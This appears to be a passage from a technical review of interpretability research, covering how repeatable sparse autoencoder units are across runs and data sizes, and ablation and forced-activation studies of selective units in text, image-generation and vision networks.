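Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether more training data makes the units more repeatable. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared unit. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

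| Training tokens | Shared units, BatchTopK | Shared units, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction with much less data was already close to that of the largest run, and most other scores didn't improve steadily. A researcher who watched only those scores could stop training while most of the units were still changing.

Agreement is higher on a looser measure, which is whether the encoder and decoder pairings choose the same partner for a unit. Even at 5 million tokens, they did so for 67% of the BatchTopK units. But the chosen partner can be a poor match. In one pair of ReLU units with a moderate cosine similarity, one unit's description was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematics and code.

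The runs may also have been less independent than they seem. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched units have the same position in both sparse autoencoders (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs did share their starting weights, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

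Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a run on a random sample of the data will eventually find the same units as a run on all of it, provided that

- both runs minimise the same objective,
- the average error in each sample approaches the true average as the data grow,
- training gets close to the best solution, and
- all the best solutions have the same units, apart from their order.

More data helps meet the second condition but can't help meet the last one, which depends on the objective and the structure of the activations, as the rotation problem did.

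### Different units for the same region

Gerasimov and colleagues think that the last condition often fails for part of a layer. Their artificial test in 32 dimensions had 80 features with directions spread throughout the space and 20 that all lay in one plane. Different runs found nearly all of the 80. A unit for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found a similar plane. A limited number of directions can cover a crowded plane in many ways, and the seed seems to determine which one a run finds.

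The real units show a similar pattern. The GPT-2 units that rarely reappeared occupied a smaller part of the space than the repeatable ones, and that part was much the same from run to run. So a unit may fail to reappear even though the structure it describes is in the activations every time. However, the smaller part's effective dimension was still about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the repeatable units. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the explanation covers every unit.

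They also found that the unrepeatable units matter less. Removing a set of repeatable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unrepeatable ones. The unrepeatable units were active less than half as often, and their descriptions more often referred to fragments of words. This is reassuring for explaining most of a model's behaviour, but less so for finding a rare category, because an average over ordinary text gives little weight to a unit that is seldom active, however important it is when the category appears.

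### Better scores and better designs

Defenders of sparse autoencoders often attribute these results to weak tests rather than a weak method. Korznikov and colleagues largely agree, and describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the two on each test.

Better tests are hard to find. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a score based on a written description of a unit depends on the quality of the description as well as the interpretability of the unit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used collection, by repeating them on the same sparse autoencoder and by trying them where the true features are known. Two measures of what happens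 when researchers switch off selected units failed more than one check, and the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed. Noise may therefore explain some of the near ties between trained and frozen versions, and some of the irregular results that Ghosh and colleagues found with more data.

Gerasimov and colleagues collected the units from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new sparse autoencoder from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This approach makes the units more repeatable but requires many training runs. It can't correct an error that occurs in every run, such as learning a single unit for "red square" when the model uses colour and shape separately. The Apollo post suggests giving the method information about how the model uses its activations, for example by training on several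 layers at once or penalising connections between units in different layers. The post adds that no public method in its basic form seems to handle all the post's examples.

There is much less evidence for vision. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders with completely random ones on four layers of CLIP by inspecting the pictures that activated rarely active units at several strengths. In two of the layers, some trained units responded to clearer concepts than the random ones did. In the other two, many trained units were ambiguous, and the difference was not always obvious. The comparison did not measure a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for any category, and CLIP learned from captions. Repeating it with DINOv3, several seeds and an untrained copy of the model would show much more directly whether a unit selective for parrots comes from training without labels.

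## Does the network use its selective units?

A unit can respond only to faces and still have no effect on the network's output. Later layers may give its activation almost no weight, or combine it with other activations that cancel it. In the network trained to recognise numbers, for example, the number units that remained from before training turned out to be unnecessary. A hit rate or an ROC area can't show whether a unit affects the output, because both only compare the unit's activation with what is in the picture.

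Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect on the output. Ablation holds the activation at a fixed value, usually 0, for every input. Forced activation holds it at a high value whether or not the category is present. If the network uses a face unit as a signal that a face is present, ablation should worsen its results on faces and little else, and forced activation should make its output more like its output for a face.

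### The sentiment unit

The best-known example comes from text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's activations, using labelled reviews, and noticed that one unit corresponded closely to sentiment. With a suitable threshold, this unit alone separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

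Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 the network wrote praise, and at −1 it wrote complaints, although some of the complaints also contained positive sentences. The negative reviews are better evidence that the unit affects sentiment, because the network would probably have written mostly favourable reviews anyway. Its training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The team judged the effect from samples, without measuring how often it worked or fixing other units for comparison.

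They concluded that this one unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this by training classifiers with and without the unit. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | IMDB | Sentiment Treebank |
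|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.77% | 91.87% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 91.46% | 88.52% |

The other units together predict sentiment at least as well as the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. So the sentiment unit summarizes sentiment very well, but the other units also contain plenty of information about it.

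This doesn't contradict the effect on generated text. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after removing the unit, so it could rely on other units instead. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value without retraining the network that generates the reviews. Neither experiment measured how much worse the network would predict ordinary reviews without the unit.

The unit doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, because Donnelly and Roegiest trained a similar network and again found a single strong sentiment unit, with positive and negative reversed. In larger language models, however, sentiment may not have its own unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) reports that a single direction, a weighted mixture of units, captures most of sentiment, and that changing activations along it affects the models' output.

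### Trees and doors in image generators

Image generators allow a more visible test. In a generative adversarial network, the generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, while a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Neither network needs labels, but people had sorted the training pictures by scene, so each generator in these experiments learned from only one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens.

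A unit in a generator comes before the picture, so a tree unit is one whose activation predicts where a tree will appear. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, measured the effect of a group of units on trees as

$$\text{effect}=\frac{E[s(x_{\text{on}})]-E[s(x_{\text{off}})]}{E[s(x)]}$$

where $s$ is the share of a picture that an automatic labelling model marks as trees, $x$ is the unchanged picture, and $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the versions with the units forced on and ablated. If trees cover 10% of the unchanged pictures, 15% with the units on and 4% with them off, the effect is 1.1. The two halves are more informative separately, because shares of 20% and 10% would give an effect of 1 even though ablation had done nothing.

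For each kind of object, Bau and colleagues searched one layer of 512 units for the 20 with the largest effect on that object. In a network that generates images of conference rooms, ablating these units removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that some objects are optional in a scene while others practically define it.

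The search selected units for their effect, so it shows that a small group can control an object, but not that the most selective units do. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), provides a better test of selectivity. It ranked the units of a church generator by how well their active regions overlapped with trees. Ablating the top 20 reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

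Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help to produce trees. Windows also seem to depend on more than one unit. In a kitchen generator, a threshold on one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but large windows often appeared when the unit was inactive.

The effect of forcing units on depended on the surroundings. When the team forced on 20 door units at one position in a church picture, a door often appeared if the position was on a building, especially over an existing window, and its size and style suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. An average over all positions would therefore understate the units' effect in suitable places.

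### Lesions in a contrastive network

The generators show that units formed without category labels can affect a network's output, but these networks produce pictures rather than recognise them. Prince and colleagues tested recognition in the AlexNet they had trained with Barlow Twins. They used the face, body, scene and word units they had identified with separate sets of pictures.

The network had no outputs for categories, so they trained a classifier on its last layer with ImageNet's labels, leaving the network unchanged. The correct class was among the classifier's top five guesses for 61.5% of pictures. They then set all the face units in every layer to 0, without retraining, and measured the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes. They did the same for the other three groups.

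Removing the face units lowered accuracy on the ten classes it affected most by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The team chose the ten classes with one set of pictures and measured the damage with another, so the large drop isn't a result of picking the worst scores. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from removing one group of units was almost unrelated to the damage from removing another.

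Removing the face units reduced accuracy most for several breeds of dog and for things that tend to appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The result for dogs fits Janini and Cichy's finding that face units in another contrastive network also respond preferentially to animals. Removing the word units reduced accuracy most for insects and for objects such as padlocks and book jackets, which suggests that "word unit" is too narrow a name.

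When Prince and colleagues removed a group of units, accuracy tended to fall more for the classes that activated the group more (an average correlation of −0.57). This is partly true by arithmetic, because setting a unit to 0 can't affect a class if the unit's activation is already 0 for every picture of that class. But a high activation could still have had no effect on the classifier, so the correlation is some evidence that the network uses these units.

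These accuracies depend on a classifier added afterwards. In a further test inside the network, the team removed the face units from only the five convolutional layers, and the next layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other things. So later layers use the earlier face units, but the team didn't measure how removing them affects performance on the crop-matching task the network learned.

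Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of units, so their results don't show that any one unit matters. Filus and Pokuciński did remove single sparse autoencoder units in their work on DINOv3, but only from the input to a classifier, after DINOv3 had finished processing the picture, so their result doesn't show whether DINOv3 itself relies on what those units represent. Testing that would require making the change in an earlier layer and running the rest of the model on the changed activations.

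### Are selective units more important than others?

Several teams have tested whether selective units matter in networks trained with labels, and their results seem at first to conflict. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the resulting increase in overall error with each unit's mean selectivity. The correlation was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so removing a more selective unit tended to increase the error less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

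They also found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training pictures, were more sensitive to losing units than networks trained on real labels. They concluded that studying highly selective units could be a misleading way to understand a network.

An overall measure can miss a unit that matters a lot to one class. Suppose a network recognises 100 kinds of room, each with 100 test pictures, and correctly identifies 70% of the pictures of each kind. One unit is important only for kitchens, while another helps a little with every kind of room.

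| | Kitchens | Each other kind of room | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unit removed | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Kitchen unit removed | 20% | 70% | 69.5% |
| General unit removed | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The general unit is twice as important as the kitchen unit if we measure importance by total accuracy, but the kitchen unit is 50 times as important if we look at the class whose accuracy falls most. Both calculations are correct, but a list of total accuracies would show a negative relationship between selectivity and importance.

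Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced total accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Spread over 365 classes, those two losses lower the total by about 0.1 points. Across the network, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a smaller drop in total accuracy and a larger drop in the worst-hit class.

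For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among the 365 classes will be partly due to chance, since each class had only 200 test pictures. Suppose removing a unit randomly changed the result for 5% of pictures, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The worst-hit class would then typically lose about 5 points. A loss of 23 points is therefore very unlikely to be luck, particularly for a class in which beds are common.

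Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer, which damaged the worst-hit class less than removing single units did. This is a strong control because the worst-hit class is picked from the same 365 classes in both cases. The result also shows that the units' own axes matter to how the network classifies pictures, as well as to how easily people can name what the units respond to.

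The selectivity measure may explain more of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues scored units for the classes the network had to recognise, but a unit can be very selective for something that many classes share. A unit that detects snow would respond to ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths, so its mean selectivity for any one scene could be low. In another scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found that units that mattered to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units that mattered to only one or none.

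The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts in that network responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts apart from other scenes, from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the layer's other 492 units instead left accuracy at 77.7%.

Removing the 20 units reduced accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Getting every ski resort wrong would lower the total by at most 0.27 points, so most of the drop must have come from other scenes that the 20 units also helped with.

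### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation shows what a trained network loses when a unit disappears. It doesn't show whether the network needed to develop selective units to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\bar S$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average mean selectivity of the network's units, excluding the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

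In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty that lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. When average selectivity was lowered to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, and below 0.10 accuracy was worse. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and a strong reward reduced accuracy to about 25%. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

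This is good evidence that a classifier doesn't need as much class selectivity in its units as it normally develops. It is consistent with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found, because a network can rely on a bed unit once it has one, even if different training would have produced an equally good network without it.

The penalised networks may have kept selective directions but rotated them away from the individual units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures of units with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Units for whole categories are most expected in those layers, so rotation could explain some of the result there.

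The experiment also provides little evidence about training without labels. It penalised selectivity for the labelled classes, which the networks still had to separate at the output. A contrastive network doesn't have to separate labelled classes, so penalising its face units might affect it differently.

### What ablation can miss or exaggerate

Backup units can make an important unit appear useless. Suppose two units respond to faces, and the next layer uses the higher of their two activations. If both respond equally strongly, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates all the information about faces. Leavitt and Morcos cite this kind of redundancy as a reason to distrust tests that remove one unit at a time.

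Some training methods, such as dropout, keep a network from depending too heavily on any one unit. Dropout switches off units at random during training. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of their scene network, removing a single unit after training did much less damage to the worst-hit class than it did without dropout. The layer also had far fewer units that matched a labelled concept, so the information about each class had probably spread across more units.

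Removing groups of units helps to reveal units that can stand in for one another. Zhou and colleagues removed the units most important to a class one after another, and accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value its activation is set to. If a unit's activation is 50 for one picture in 100 and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never has, whereas 0 is its usual value. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks with ReLU, setting units to 0 did less damage than setting them to their averages.

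However, zero isn't always a typical activation. Le and colleagues' face unit could have negative activations, and zero lies between its usual activations for faces and for other pictures. The safest replacement value for such a unit may be its activation for another picture, chosen at random. Each value would then be normal for that unit, though it might still be unusual in combination with the other units' activations.

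Forced activation has the same problem. The sentiment unit's value normally rises and falls as a review becomes more positive or negative, so holding it at 1 or −1 from the first character to the last puts the network in a state that would rarely occur in training. The resulting text shows that the unit can influence sentiment, but the effect may be stronger than in ordinary use.

A large enough change can also damage a network, whatever the units represent. Prince and colleagues controlled for this by removing random groups with the same number of units in each layer, and found that these removals caused no meaningful differences in damage between classes. This is strong evidence that the pattern of damage depends on which units they removed. But if the face units were ten times as active as the random ones for pictures of dogs, removing them would be a much larger change for those pictures.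 Random groups matched for total activation would be a stricter test.

Generic damage is a less likely explanation when ablating units improves the output. Bau and colleagues identified 20 units in an image generator that were active where its pictures had visible flaws. Ablating them reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units gave 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons.
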